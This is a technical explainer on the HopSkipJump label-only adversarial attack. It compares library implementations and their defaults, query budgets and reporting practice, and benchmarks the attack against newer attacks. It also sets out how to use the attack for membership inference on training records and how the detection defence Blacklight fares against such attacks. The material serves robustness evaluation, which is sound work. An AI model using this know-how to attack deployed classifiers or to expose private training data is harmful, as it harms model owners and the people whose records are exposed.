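Most evaluators run HopSkipJump from a software library, and the libraries do not all run the same attack. On an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, MindSpore's default settings use about 6,600 queries and Holistic AI's use about 24,600, mostly because the default number of cycles differs. The libraries also differ in probe length and in which image they return.

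### The implementations and their upkeep

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library that provides evasion attacks "under a common interface", according to its *art.attacks.evasion* page. An evaluator can therefore run HopSkipJump and other attacks on the same classifier object. HEART extends ART's HopSkipJump class with a query counter and a log of distances, and leaves the binary search and the probe radius unchanged. Holistic AI wrote its port for tables instead of images, so it accepts a data frame and treats each row as one input.

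Foolbox includes the attack, along with the noise scan that Chen and colleagues used to start their untargeted runs. Foolbox 3 runs directly on models built in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. Chen and colleagues say that CleverHans, another Python package, also includes their algorithm. They published their own code too, which requires TensorFlow and includes a script that attacks a CIFAR-10 network in both norms, with or without a target.

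The evidence on which of these still receive maintenance in 2026 is thin:

- **ART.** OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, an entry in a directory of research code, ranks ART as the strongest maintained implementation. The ranking relies on signals such as the presence of automated tests, and the entry cites no recent release.
- **Foolbox.** Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native*, a page in an index of open-source software, counts no commits in the year before its last check. OpenTrain AI's entry on the paper by Brendel and colleagues dates the last push to 3 December 2025. Both can be right if the push came after the count. The project tests against PyTorch 1.10.1, an old version, although its developers expect newer ones to work.
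- **The authors' code.** The copy that Ecosyste.ms indexes received its last push at about the time someone created it, and it has no numbered releases. It is more useful as a record of the authors' method than as a tool for a current model.

ART looks like the safest choice for new work, but an evaluator should check the date of its latest release. In *bethgelab/foolbox*, Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) list a HopSkipJump bug fix in Foolbox 3.3.2 but don't describe the bug. Results from earlier Foolbox releases may therefore not be reproducible with later ones.

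### The default settings

HEART and Holistic AI share the same setting names and defaults. MindSpore uses different ones:

| Meaning | HEART and Holistic AI | MindSpore |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cycles | `max_iter` = 50 | `num_iterations` = 20 |
| Probes in the first batch | `init_eval` = 100 | `init_num_evals` = 100 |
| Most probes allowed in one batch | `max_eval` = 10,000 | `max_num_evals` = 1,000 |
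| Distance to minimise | `norm` = 2 | `constraint` = L2 |
| Goal | `targeted` = False | Untargeted if the call gives no labels |
| Noise images to try as a start | `init_size` = 100 | About 1,000, not adjustable |
| Images sent to the model at once | `batch_size` = 64 | `batch_size` = 32 |
| Step-size rule | Halving | Halving, or a grid search over 20 sizes |
| Range of input values | From the classifier or the data in HEART, from the data in Holistic AI | 0 to 1 |

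`batch_size` only sets how many images the model processes at a time, so it affects speed and memory but not the result. It is separate from B, the batch size of the normal estimate. Holistic AI's code stores the value but never uses it.

MindSpore's documentation gives 64 as the default number of cycles, but the code sets 20. Anyone who runs the attack with default settings but calculates the query budget from the documentation would overstate it more than fivefold.

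MindSpore also treats any labels in the call as target labels. Suppose an evaluator who wants an untargeted attack passes the true labels, as many other attacks require. The code then looks for noise that the classifier puts in the correct class. If it finds some, the binary search moves almost all the way back to x*, because x* already has the "target" label. The evaluator gets back a nearly unchanged image marked as a success, because the success flag records only whether the code found a starting image.

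Holistic AI's code takes a single range from the smallest and largest values in the whole table. If one column holds ages and another holds incomes of up to 100,000, the random starting rows include ages in the tens of thousands. The income column also dominates the distance. Putting all columns on a common scale before the attack avoids both problems.

The usage example in HEART's documentation sets both `init_eval` and `max_eval` to 10, so every batch has 10 probes. On CIFAR-10, the flat-boundary formula gives such a batch an alignment of about 0.05, a third of the value for 100 probes. An evaluator who copies these settings into a robustness test would run a much weaker attack.

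### Where the code departs from the paper

After the first cycle, Holistic AI's L2 version uses probes 1% as long as the current distance, as its L-infinity version does. This is 0.01 × d times the paper's radius, where d is the input dimension, or about 8 times on MNIST, 31 times on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 times on ImageNet. The image datasets only illustrate the rule, since the port works on tabular data.

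The longer probes are less affected by rounding but more affected by the boundary's curvature. At a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with a boundary that bends no more sharply than a sphere of radius 10, Theorem 2 guarantees that the expected estimate has an alignment of at least 0.997 with the boundary normal if the attack uses the paper's probe radius. It gives no guarantee for the longer radius. The theorem's bound is often far too pessimistic, so the actual loss of alignment may be small.

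MindSpore keeps the paper's tolerance and, after the first cycle, the paper's radius.

MindSpore, like Holistic AI, sets the probe radius for the first batch to a tenth of the input range, however close the starting image is to x*. On CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.1. At a starting distance of 2, that is about 150 times the paper's value, so the estimate describes the boundary over a much wider area.

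The attack normally subtracts the baseline, the mean indicator of the batch, from each indicator. If the indicators are all +1 or all −1, every term becomes zero, which leaves no direction to step in. Both ports then skip the baseline and average the probe directions, reversing the sign if the indicators are all −1.

This keeps the run going, but if no probe reached the boundary, the average is only a random direction. The attack has used at least 100 queries to get it and gives no warning. Batches in which every probe gets the same label should be very rare when the boundary is nearly flat and the labels are consistent. With the paper's tolerance and probe radius, the largest gap that the binary search can leave is about one standard deviation of a probe's movement along the normal. Even then, only about 84% of probes are adversarial, and the chance of 100 adversarial probes in a row is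 less than one in ten million. Several such batches suggest that something, such as a service that rounds pixel values, is removing the perturbations before they reach the classifier.

Both ports clip each probe to the valid input range, then average the clipped displacements instead of the original random directions. A black pixel can only become brighter, so its average displacement is positive even if it has no effect on the label. Subtracting the baseline removes most of this bias because it cancels the shift common to all the displacements.

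HEART and Holistic AI start a targeted run from a real image only if the evaluator supplies one through the `x_adv_init` argument. Otherwise they start from noise, which will usually fail if the model has 1,000 classes.

The published algorithm ends with a binary search, so the image it returns lies just across the boundary. HEART and Holistic AI run the search at the start of each cycle, end the cycle with a step that usually moves away from x*, and return the image produced by that step.

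After 50 cycles, the last step can be as long as 1/√50, or 14%, of the current distance. In the L-infinity version, it usually increases the largest pixel change by the full 14%. After 10 cycles, the increase can reach 32%. The L2 distance grows less because most of the step is sideways. With an alignment of 0.36, a full step after 50 cycles adds about 6% if it starts where the normal points straight away from x*. The added distance makes the upper bound looser than necessary. One more binary search between the returned image and x* removes the excess with fewer than 20 queries on CIFAR-10 in the L2 version. MindSpore's code already ends every cycle with a search.

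According to comments in Holistic AI's code, the rules for the probe radius and for identical batches follow the authors' original program where it differs from the paper. If so, the published experiments may have used these rules too. HEART's file does not define θ or δ, since it inherits them from ART. Holistic AI's port shares HEART's settings and almost all of its main loop, so the port's rules probably match ART's. The installed source is still the best place to check a value before quoting it for ART.

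### What a run costs

Each cycle needs a batch of 100√t probes, one binary search, and at least one query to test the step. Adding up the batches gives roughly 67 × T^1.5 probes for a run of T cycles, so twice as many cycles take about 2.8 times as many probes. For the L2 version on CIFAR-10, the totals are:

| Cycles | Probes | All queries, paper's tolerance | All queries, Holistic AI's tolerance |
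|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 840 | 950 | 910 |
| 10 | 2,250 | 2,460 | 2,390 |
| 20 | 6,170 | 6,560 | 6,450 |
| 50 | 23,900 | 24,900 | 24,600 |

The third column includes the paper's final search. Both totals assume that the first step tried always succeeds, and each halving of the step adds one query. They also leave out the search for a starting image, which takes at least 11 queries by halving and can use a tenth of a 1,000-query budget with a scan like Foolbox's.

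A budget of 1,000 queries therefore covers only about five cycles, and the 25,000 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed cover about 50. Image size hardly changes these counts, because larger images lengthen only the binary searches. On ImageNet with the paper's tolerance, 50 cycles take about 25,300 queries.

A service's rate limit determines how long these queries take. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute for Google's cloud vision service. At one image per request, 50 cycles would take about 14 minutes when attacking a single image and nearly 10 days when attacking 1,000.

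When the attack runs on a local copy of the model, the binary searches account for a larger share of the calls to the model than of the queries. The model can process a cycle's probes in batches, but each query in a binary search depends on the previous answer and so needs its own call. With 64 images per call and Holistic AI's tolerance, the probes of a 50-cycle run need about 400 calls, while the searches and steps need at least 700. Attacking several images in parallel would put more images in each of those calls, but both HEART and Holistic AI process one image after another.

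### A maximum that is not a budget

None of the three ports in the settings table has an option for the total number of queries. The closest setting, the maximum number of evaluations (`max_eval` or `max_num_evals`), limits a single gradient estimate, not the whole run, as the developers of the original code warn in the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. They advise anyone comparing attacks to add a separate query counter, and to raise the number of iterations if the attack needs a larger budget.

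At the default settings, the `max_eval` limit of 10,000 has no effect, because the largest batch in a 50-cycle run has only 707 probes. If a researcher sets `max_eval` to 1,000 to compare a new attack with HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump still uses about 24,600. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet that Chen and colleagues attacked, the new attack would then be compared with a median L2 distance less than a quarter of what HopSkipJump can reach with 1,000 queries.

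Lowering `max_eval` far enough does reduce the total number of queries. At 100, a 50-cycle run takes about 5,700 queries, but the batches never grow, so the late estimates, which need the most accuracy, are no better than the first. Reducing the number of cycles is a better way to save queries.

Iteration counts are no better for comparing attacks. By default, Foolbox runs Boundary Attack for 25,000 steps of one or two queries each, whereas a single HopSkipJump iteration takes hundreds of queries.

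A reliable counter sits between the attack and the model and adds the number of images in each call, since a call with 100 probes is 100 queries. It can also store the closest adversarial image so far and stop the run when the budget is used up. The evaluator can then report the best distance at 1,000 or 5,000 queries, even in the middle of a cycle. This also handles an unfinished last step and cycles that increase the distance.

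HEART and MindSpore have their own query counters, but only HEART's includes the query that classifies the original image. HEART resets its count whenever the evaluator calls the attack again, so the total for a run resumed in several stages is the sum of the counts from each call.

HEART also logs the distance of each adversarial image and the query at which it appeared, so you can plot progress against queries. However, it logs a distance for every noise image it tries as a starting point, but a query number only for the adversarial ones. The list of distances can therefore be longer than the list of query numbers. Removing the extra distances from the front of their list realigns the two.

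### What a report should state

Given these differences, "we ran HopSkipJump with default settings" does not tell a reader what happened. A usable report includes:

- the library and its version, with any changes to the code;
- the distance that the attack minimised and the scale of the input values, since an L2 distance of 0.56 on a scale of 0 to 1 becomes 143 on a scale of 0 to 255;
- the goal, and for targeted attacks how the evaluator chose the target classes;
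- the starting images, and the number of starts per input;
- the total queries per input, including the start, and whether this is a fixed limit or an average;
- the number of cycles, the size of the first batch, and the rules for θ and δ;
- whether each distance belongs to the last image or to the closest one in the run;
- the number of inputs in the test, and how many of them the classifier already got wrong;
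- the number of failed runs, and how the summary treats them.

When a run fails, some libraries return the original image unchanged, at a distance of zero. Including those zeros in an average makes the classifier look less robust than the attack has shown. If the evaluator counts each failure as an infinite distance instead, the median is still usable as long as fewer than half of the runs fail.

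For example, a report might read: "We ran MindSpore's untargeted L2 HopSkipJump on 1,000 correctly classified images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Each image got one noise start and at most 6,600 queries, including those used to find the start. We kept the closest adversarial image for each. The attack found no starting image for 3 of the 1,000, and we counted their distances as infinite." If an appendix lists the software version and the remaining settings, another evaluator could repeat the test.

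### Measuring distance to detect training data

HopSkipJump can also be used outside robustness testing, for label-only membership inference. The attacker has a record, such as a photograph or a medical entry, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, especially if the model overfits, so a record unusually far from the boundary is more likely to be a training example.

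If the model classifies the record correctly, the attacker runs an untargeted HopSkipJump attack from the record and measures the distance to the closest adversarial input. If the model misclassifies the record, the attacker sets the distance to zero. When the distance exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training set. The threshold can come from records whose status the attacker knows, or from a substitute model that the attacker trains on similar data. Since the method needs only labels, a developer cannot prevent it by hiding the confidence scores.

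Another method uses only one query and guesses "member" whenever the model's label is correct. Suppose a model is right on all its training records and on 80% of other records, and half of the records in the test are members. This guess is correct 60% of the time. Measuring distances is worthwhile only if it can separate members from non-members among the records that the model classifies correctly.

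Membership inference needs a different kind of accuracy from a robustness test. Suppose a member is 0.30 from the boundary, a non-member is 0.20 away, and short runs overestimate both distances by 50%. The measured distances are 0.45 and 0.30, and a threshold between them still separates the two records. But a threshold of 0.25, set using longer and more accurate runs, would label both as members. The attacker therefore has to set the threshold with the same library, starting method and number of queries as the attack. Errors that vary from run to run do more harm than a constant overestimate because they can reverse the order of the two distances.

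A failed run that returns the original record is especially misleading, because a distance of zero counts as evidence against membership. The attacker should leave such records undecided or rerun the attack from another starting point.

The number of queries required limits how many records an attacker can test. Testing 1,000 records would take about 25 million queries at 50 cycles per record, or about 2.4 million at 10 cycles. A developer who audits a model for this kind of leak needs just as many queries but can run them locally.

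## How well the attack performs

When HopSkipJump appeared, it found adversarial images closer to the originals than the other label-only attacks its authors tested, especially with few queries. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, several newer attacks do better with the same number of queries. Many of them search a smaller space of directions or take gradients from a substitute classifier, but some do neither.

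### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, spread evenly over the classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. For ImageNet they used only 100 images from 10 randomly chosen classes, so those results are less certain. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet on both CIFAR collections, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each attack could use up to 25,000 queries per image.

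They compared HopSkipJump with three other attacks, using the public code and suggested settings for each:

- Boundary Attack, the random walk along the boundary.
- Opt Attack, the ray-search attack that preceded Sign-OPT. It measures the distance to the boundary in slightly different directions, which takes a binary search each time.
- Limited Attack, which builds a stand-in for the missing scores from labels. It took part only in the targeted L-infinity tests, and the paper's table of medians leaves it out.

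Some of the median distances were:

| Test | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted L2 | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted L2 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted L2 | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted L-infinity | 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted L2 | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
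| ImageNet, untargeted L2 | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted L2 | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump had the lowest median distance in all 72 combinations of dataset, network, goal, distance metric and query budget in the full table. Its lead was usually largest at small budgets. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Boundary Attack's L2 distance was five times HopSkipJump's after 1,000 queries but only twice as large after 20,000. On MNIST, the two attacks' distances were almost equal after 20,000 queries. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's distance was 2.30 after 5,000 queries, which was smaller than Boundary Attack's after 20,000.

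In the L-infinity test on CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's untargeted adversarial images were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same share. The comparison favours HopSkipJump because Boundary Attack minimises only the L2 distance.

The network affected the attack's performance much less than the dataset did. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack's median L2 distance was 0.56 for the ResNet and 0.48 for the much deeper DenseNet.

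### Why targeted attacks end further away

The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks grows with the number of classes. These are the L2 medians after 20,000 queries, with the ResNet on both CIFAR collections:

| Dataset | Classes | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.48 | 1.96 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
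| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 | 13 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make the fairest comparison because their images are the same size and the networks have the same design. CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes for each image instead of 9, so at least one is likely to be very close to the original image, and the untargeted distance is half as large. The extra classes don't help a targeted attack in this way, because its target class is chosen at random.

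The more distant starting image explains another part of the gap. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the targeted distance was about 31 times the untargeted one after 1,000 queries but only 4.8 times after 20,000, so most of the early gap was distance the attack had not yet covered. On ImageNet, the ratio rose from 7 after 1,000 queries to 17 after 5,000, then fell to 13 after 20,000, so the gap had only begun to narrow when the query budget ran out.

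An evaluator should expect a targeted test to need many more queries than an untargeted one. Judging by example images, Chen and colleagues estimated that a good ImageNet result takes about 1,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 10,000 to 20,000 for a targeted one.

### Compared with gradient-based attacks

Chen and colleagues also cite results for two targeted attacks that use gradients. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 distance of 0.33, and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) had an average L-infinity distance of 0.014. In targeted attacks on the ResNet, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance was 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000, while its median L-infinity distance fell from 0.028 to 0.010.

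HopSkipJump's final figures are lower, but this does not show that it is the stronger attack, because a few images with very large distances raise an average much more than a median.

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's targeted attack remained far behind the gradient-based attack BIM. Its median L-infinity distance was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, while BIM's average was 0.01. Chen and colleagues say that the untargeted version matches the gradient-based figures after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but those figures are for targeted attacks, which are harder.

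### Tests on defended classifiers

Chen and colleagues then attacked several defended classifiers on MNIST. They tested defensive distillation, adversarial training, a random forest and a randomised classifier, whose changing labels cause separate problems.

Defensive distillation leaves the usual gradient-based attacks with almost no gradient to follow, but it did not noticeably slow HopSkipJump. The attack found an adversarial image within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 for 86% of images after 1,000 queries and for 99% after 50,000. Its L2 version succeeded within a distance of 3.0 on 91% of images after 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack included to test this defence.

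**Adversarial training.** The defender trains the network on adversarial examples, which can move the boundary further from the images. With the same L-infinity limit of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images. The classifier's accuracy was 87.58% under attack, which implies about 98.4% without an attack.

The same attack succeeded on 99% of images in the distillation test, with the same distance limit and number of queries. An evaluator can use this kind of contrast to distinguish a defence that only hides the gradient from one that makes adversarial images harder to find.

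BIM succeeded on 7.4% of images against the adversarially trained network, so it missed some adversarial images even though it used the network's gradients. Those gradients may be slightly misleading, or BIM may be too simple an attack to find the rest. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but testing with BIM alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

Chen and colleagues also tested a classifier that binarised each image, setting pixels above a threshold to 1 and those below it to 0, then passed the result to a random forest. Neither step has a useful gradient. They tried two thresholds and used only the untargeted L2 attack.

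With a threshold of 0.1, about 96% of adversarial images were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a change of that size is enough to erase the digit. Raising every dark pixel to just above 0.1 changes the image by at most about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and after thresholding the forest receives a completely white image. It always gives that image the same label, which is wrong for about nine digits in ten.

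The result for a threshold of 0.5 is stronger evidence. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so each must change by at least 0.4 to cross the threshold. A distance of 3 can flip at most 56 such pixels. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, and 99% of its adversarial images were within that distance after 25,000. Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

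The attack can work on the forest because a boundary has a normal direction even when the classifier has no gradient. The forest's label changes only when a pixel crosses the threshold, so the boundary is flat and perpendicular to one pixel's axis almost everywhere. A batch of short probes can identify that pixel, but it reveals little about which other pixels matter.

### Three recent comparisons

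Researchers still use HopSkipJump as a baseline for new attacks. Three recent papers show where it stands:

- Xu and colleagues measured mean L2 distances on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.
- Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, tested untargeted attacks with budgets of 300 to 500 queries on 100 images per dataset.
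- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measured how often untargeted attacks succeed within a fixed L-infinity distance, using 200 images per test.

The table compares HopSkipJump's result with the best result in each test. Lower distances and higher success rates are better for the attacker. ViT-B, Swin Transformer and the CLIP model are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The CLIP test used ObjectNet, a collection of images of objects in unfamiliar contexts, and all the other tests used ImageNet.

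| Comparison | Model | Goal and distance | Queries | Measure | HopSkipJump | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chistyakova and Pautov | ResNet-50 | Untargeted L2 | 500 | Mean distance | 48.8 | 35.1 (Contract And Conquer) |
| Chistyakova and Pautov | ViT-B | Untargeted L2 | 500 | Mean distance | 70.1 | 38.8 (PAR) |
| Chistyakova and Pautov | ViT-B | Untargeted L-infinity | 500 | Mean distance | 0.563 | 0.165 (Contract And Conquer) |
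| Xu and colleagues | Inception-v4 | Untargeted L2 | 10,000 | Mean distance | 11.65 | 3.05 (PARS-OPT) |
| Xu and colleagues | Swin Transformer | Untargeted L2 | 10,000 | Mean distance | 10.64 | 3.23 (PARS-OPT) |
| Xu and colleagues | Swin Transformer | Targeted L2 | 20,000 | Mean distance | 12.75 | 3.79 (ARS-OPT-S) |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted L-infinity, limit 0.05 | 500 | Success rate | 20.5% | 92.0% (DPAttack) |
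| Liu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-H-14 | Untargeted L-infinity, limit 0.05 | 500 | Success rate | 23.5% | 67.5% (DPAttack) |

The second row leaves out AdvViT, an attack designed for vision transformers. Its mean distance was lower, at 34.5, but it found no adversarial image for a quarter of the originals.

A newer attack's distance in one paper cannot be compared with HopSkipJump's distance in another. On Swin Transformer, HopSkipJump's untargeted mean was 45.86 after 2,000 queries. In the original experiments, its median was 9.75 after 1,000 queries on images of the same size. The networks differ, and a mean gives more weight than a median to the images on which the attack does badly.

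### How much extra information helps

Many of the attacks that beat HopSkipJump in the tests by Xu and colleagues search a smaller space of directions or use substitute classifiers. These are mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Extra help | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
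| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| SurFree | None | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA | Smaller space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| SQBA | One substitute | 19.03 | 7.42 | 20.40 | 7.56 |
| PARS-OPT | Two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

ARS-OPT is the ray-search attack with momentum that Xu and colleagues propose. PARS-OPT and ARS-OPT-S are versions of it.

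Without extra help, other attacks differ only modestly from HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's distance was 25% lower than HopSkipJump's on Inception-v4 and 7% lower on Swin Transformer. ARS-OPT's was 20% and 32% lower, respectively. SurFree, which doesn't estimate a gradient, had a smaller distance than HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries but a larger one after 10,000.

QEBA is built on HopSkipJump, so it shows most clearly how much a smaller space helps. After 10,000 queries, it cut the distance by a factor of 3.2 on Inception-v4 but only 1.5 on Swin Transformer. The share of the boundary normal that lies in the chosen space seems to vary between networks.

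The size of the gain is plausible. ARS-OPT-S draws its directions from a space with 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, 16 times fewer than an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels. The alignment of a small batch is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, so it would be about four times as high if the whole normal lay in the smaller space.

Substitute classifiers help most when few queries are available. On Inception-v4, PARS-OPT got closer to the original images with 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 10,000. But the substitutes have to resemble the target. When PARS-OPT attacked Swin Transformer with only a ResNet-50 as a substitute, its distance from the original images after 2,000 queries was 29.26. Adding ConViT, another vision transformer, reduced it to 12.73. Good substitutes are easy to find for ImageNet because many trained networks are public, but an attacker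 who faces a private medical classifier may have none.

HopSkipJump performed better in some targeted attacks. On Swin Transformer, it reached a lower mean distance after 20,000 queries than eight of the ten older attacks with targeted results, including three that used substitute models. QEBA and CGBA-H, which both search a smaller space, did better, as did the new attacks by Xu and colleagues. On Inception-v4, however, most of the same attacks beat HopSkipJump, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another.

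### With about 500 queries

On ImageNet, the first three cycles of HopSkipJump's L2 version use about 495 queries with the paper's tolerance, not counting the search for a starting image. A budget of 500 queries therefore allows at most three full cycles, and the result depends heavily on the starting image and the first binary search.

Chistyakova and Pautov tested HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT on ResNet-50 and found almost the same L2 distance for both, 48.8 and 48.0. Their own attack, Contract And Conquer, reached 35.1. It trains a small substitute network on the target's labels for a few hundred images, attacks the substitute using gradients, and checks the result on the target. If the check fails, it adds the failed image to the training data and tries again in a smaller region.

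Contract And Conquer requires more than label access. For each image under attack, it picks training images from a pool of 10,000, so the attacker needs a supply of suitable data. It also has to retrain a network after every failed check. HopSkipJump needs no such data or retraining, but it makes poor use of so few queries.

Contract And Conquer's advantage over HopSkipJump almost disappeared for small images in L2. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a budget of 300 queries, Contract And Conquer and HopSkipJump had mean distances of 2.68 and 2.70. This difference is negligible for 100 images and a HopSkipJump standard deviation of 2.6. In L-infinity, Contract And Conquer still led by 0.061 to 0.082.

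On ViT-B, PAR reached the lowest L2 distance, 38.8, among the attacks that succeeded on every image. PAR removes unnecessary noise from an adversarial image one patch at a time, and it used no substitute model and only 322 queries on average. When Chistyakova and Pautov used PAR to provide HopSkipJump's starting images, HopSkipJump's mean distance fell from 70.1 to 56.5, which is more evidence that a good start matters but is still larger than the distance PAR reached alone. If the combined runs started from images as good as PAR's final ones, HopSkipJump made them worse, and keeping the closest image from each run would have avoided the loss.

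The absolute distances in this comparison call for some caution because two of them are larger than the attacks' settings suggest. Contract And Conquer starts with a search radius of 0.125 in L-infinity, but its mean distance on ResNet-50 is 0.153. Square Attack, a score-based attack in the same paper, has a limit of 32/255, or about 0.125, but a reported distance of 0.250. The settings and the results may use different pixel scales. If the results for all the attacks use the same scale, their ranking is unaffected.

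### Success within a fixed L-infinity distance

HopSkipJump's weakest recent results are in the L-infinity tests by Liu and colleagues. With a limit of 0.05 on ResNet-50, the success rates were:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

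The three leading attacks try only changes that move every pixel up or down by the same amount, which suits the L-infinity distance, and they do not estimate the normal. RayS starts by reversing the direction of change for half the image, and keeps the reversal if it brings the boundary closer. It then does the same with smaller and smaller blocks. HopSkipJump instead estimates a separate sign for every pixel, and its early estimates on ImageNet can be little better than chance.

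RayS and ADBA need no substitute classifier. ADBA uses the same search as RayS but compares two candidate changes directly, which avoids most of the binary searches. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack takes its first direction from the image's frequency content and reverses blocks that follow that direction's pattern.

HopSkipJump's figures in this table are hard to reconcile with the original experiments. Chen and colleagues found a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50. At least half of their images were therefore well within the limit of 0.05, compared with 21% in this table. The newer test used 200 images, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

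With budgets of 1,000 queries or more, half of HopSkipJump's successes came within about 150 queries, and raising the budget further added almost no successes. In the original experiments, however, the median distance fell by 70% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Something may have stopped the newer runs from improving, such as a setting that limits the number of cycles or a version of the attack that minimises the L2 distance. The published rates alone are not enough to confirm either explanation.

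Even if the original HopSkipJump figures are right, RayS would probably still lead at small query budgets. In the original experiments, HopSkipJump's median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so fewer than half of the images were within 0.05, whereas RayS succeeded on 89.5%. The size of HopSkipJump's disadvantage at 5,000 queries is uncertain.

The same doubt applies to the other results in this paper. On the CLIP model, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 40% of images after 40,000 queries, compared with 95.5% for RayS. With a limit of 1,000 queries against adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 10.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 20.5% and 44.5% for RayS. An evaluator who used only HopSkipJump in these tests would have greatly overstated the networks' robustness.

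Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks against Blacklight, a defence that looks for series of similar queries. Blacklight detected every run of HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA, and it detected HopSkipJump after 9 queries on average. DPAttack escaped detection completely when random noise was added to its queries, but Blacklight detected more than three quarters of its runs without the noise. Liu and colleagues did not report adding noise to the other attacks' queries, so the test does not show whether Blacklight would detect HopSkipJump if an attacker adapted it.

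### Who ran the comparisons

All of these comparisons, including the original experiments, come from researchers introducing their own attacks. They know their own method best and have more reason to tune it than to tune a baseline. They also choose the distance, the budget and the networks. For example, Contract And Conquer looks best in L-infinity at 500 queries, and its authors chose to test at about that budget.

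A paper's results can be right even when its own method wins, but a ranking is more persuasive when it comes from a group that did not invent the winning attack. Xu and colleagues, who did not invent Sign-OPT, found it ahead of HopSkipJump after 10,000 untargeted queries on both networks. Liu and colleagues, who did not invent RayS, found the same for that attack on every network discussed here. A badly configured baseline could distort these rankings too.

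A benchmark run by people who aren't promoting their own attack would be better evidence, and BlackboxBench is a natural place to look for one. An evaluator can also run HopSkipJump and one newer attack against a particular classifier to see which gives the tighter upper bound, using the same 100 images, the same starting images where possible, and a shared query counter. RayS is a sensible second attack for L-infinity tests and QEBA for L2 tests, since neither needs a substitute classifier.

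## When the attack fails and how to recognise it

A failed HopSkipJump run usually still returns an image and a distance, with no error message. Most failures make a classifier look more robust than it is, but some make it look less robust. An evaluator has to know which kind occurred before using the distance.

### Labels that change between identical queries

Some classifiers don't always give the same image the same label. This can happen when a defence adds random noise to each input, a service spreads its queries over several models, or people supply the labels.

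The binary search is the weak point, because it never returns to a part of the interval it has discarded. In the earlier example, the search line had length 10 and the boundary was at α = 0.30. If the first query, at 0.5, wrongly returns −1, the search discards everything below 0.5 and ends at distance 5 instead of 3. If the second query, at 0.25, wrongly returns +1, the search discards everything above 0.25 and ends at distance 2.5. The image at that distance is closer to x* than the boundary is, and the classifier normally labels it correctly, so the reported distance is too small.

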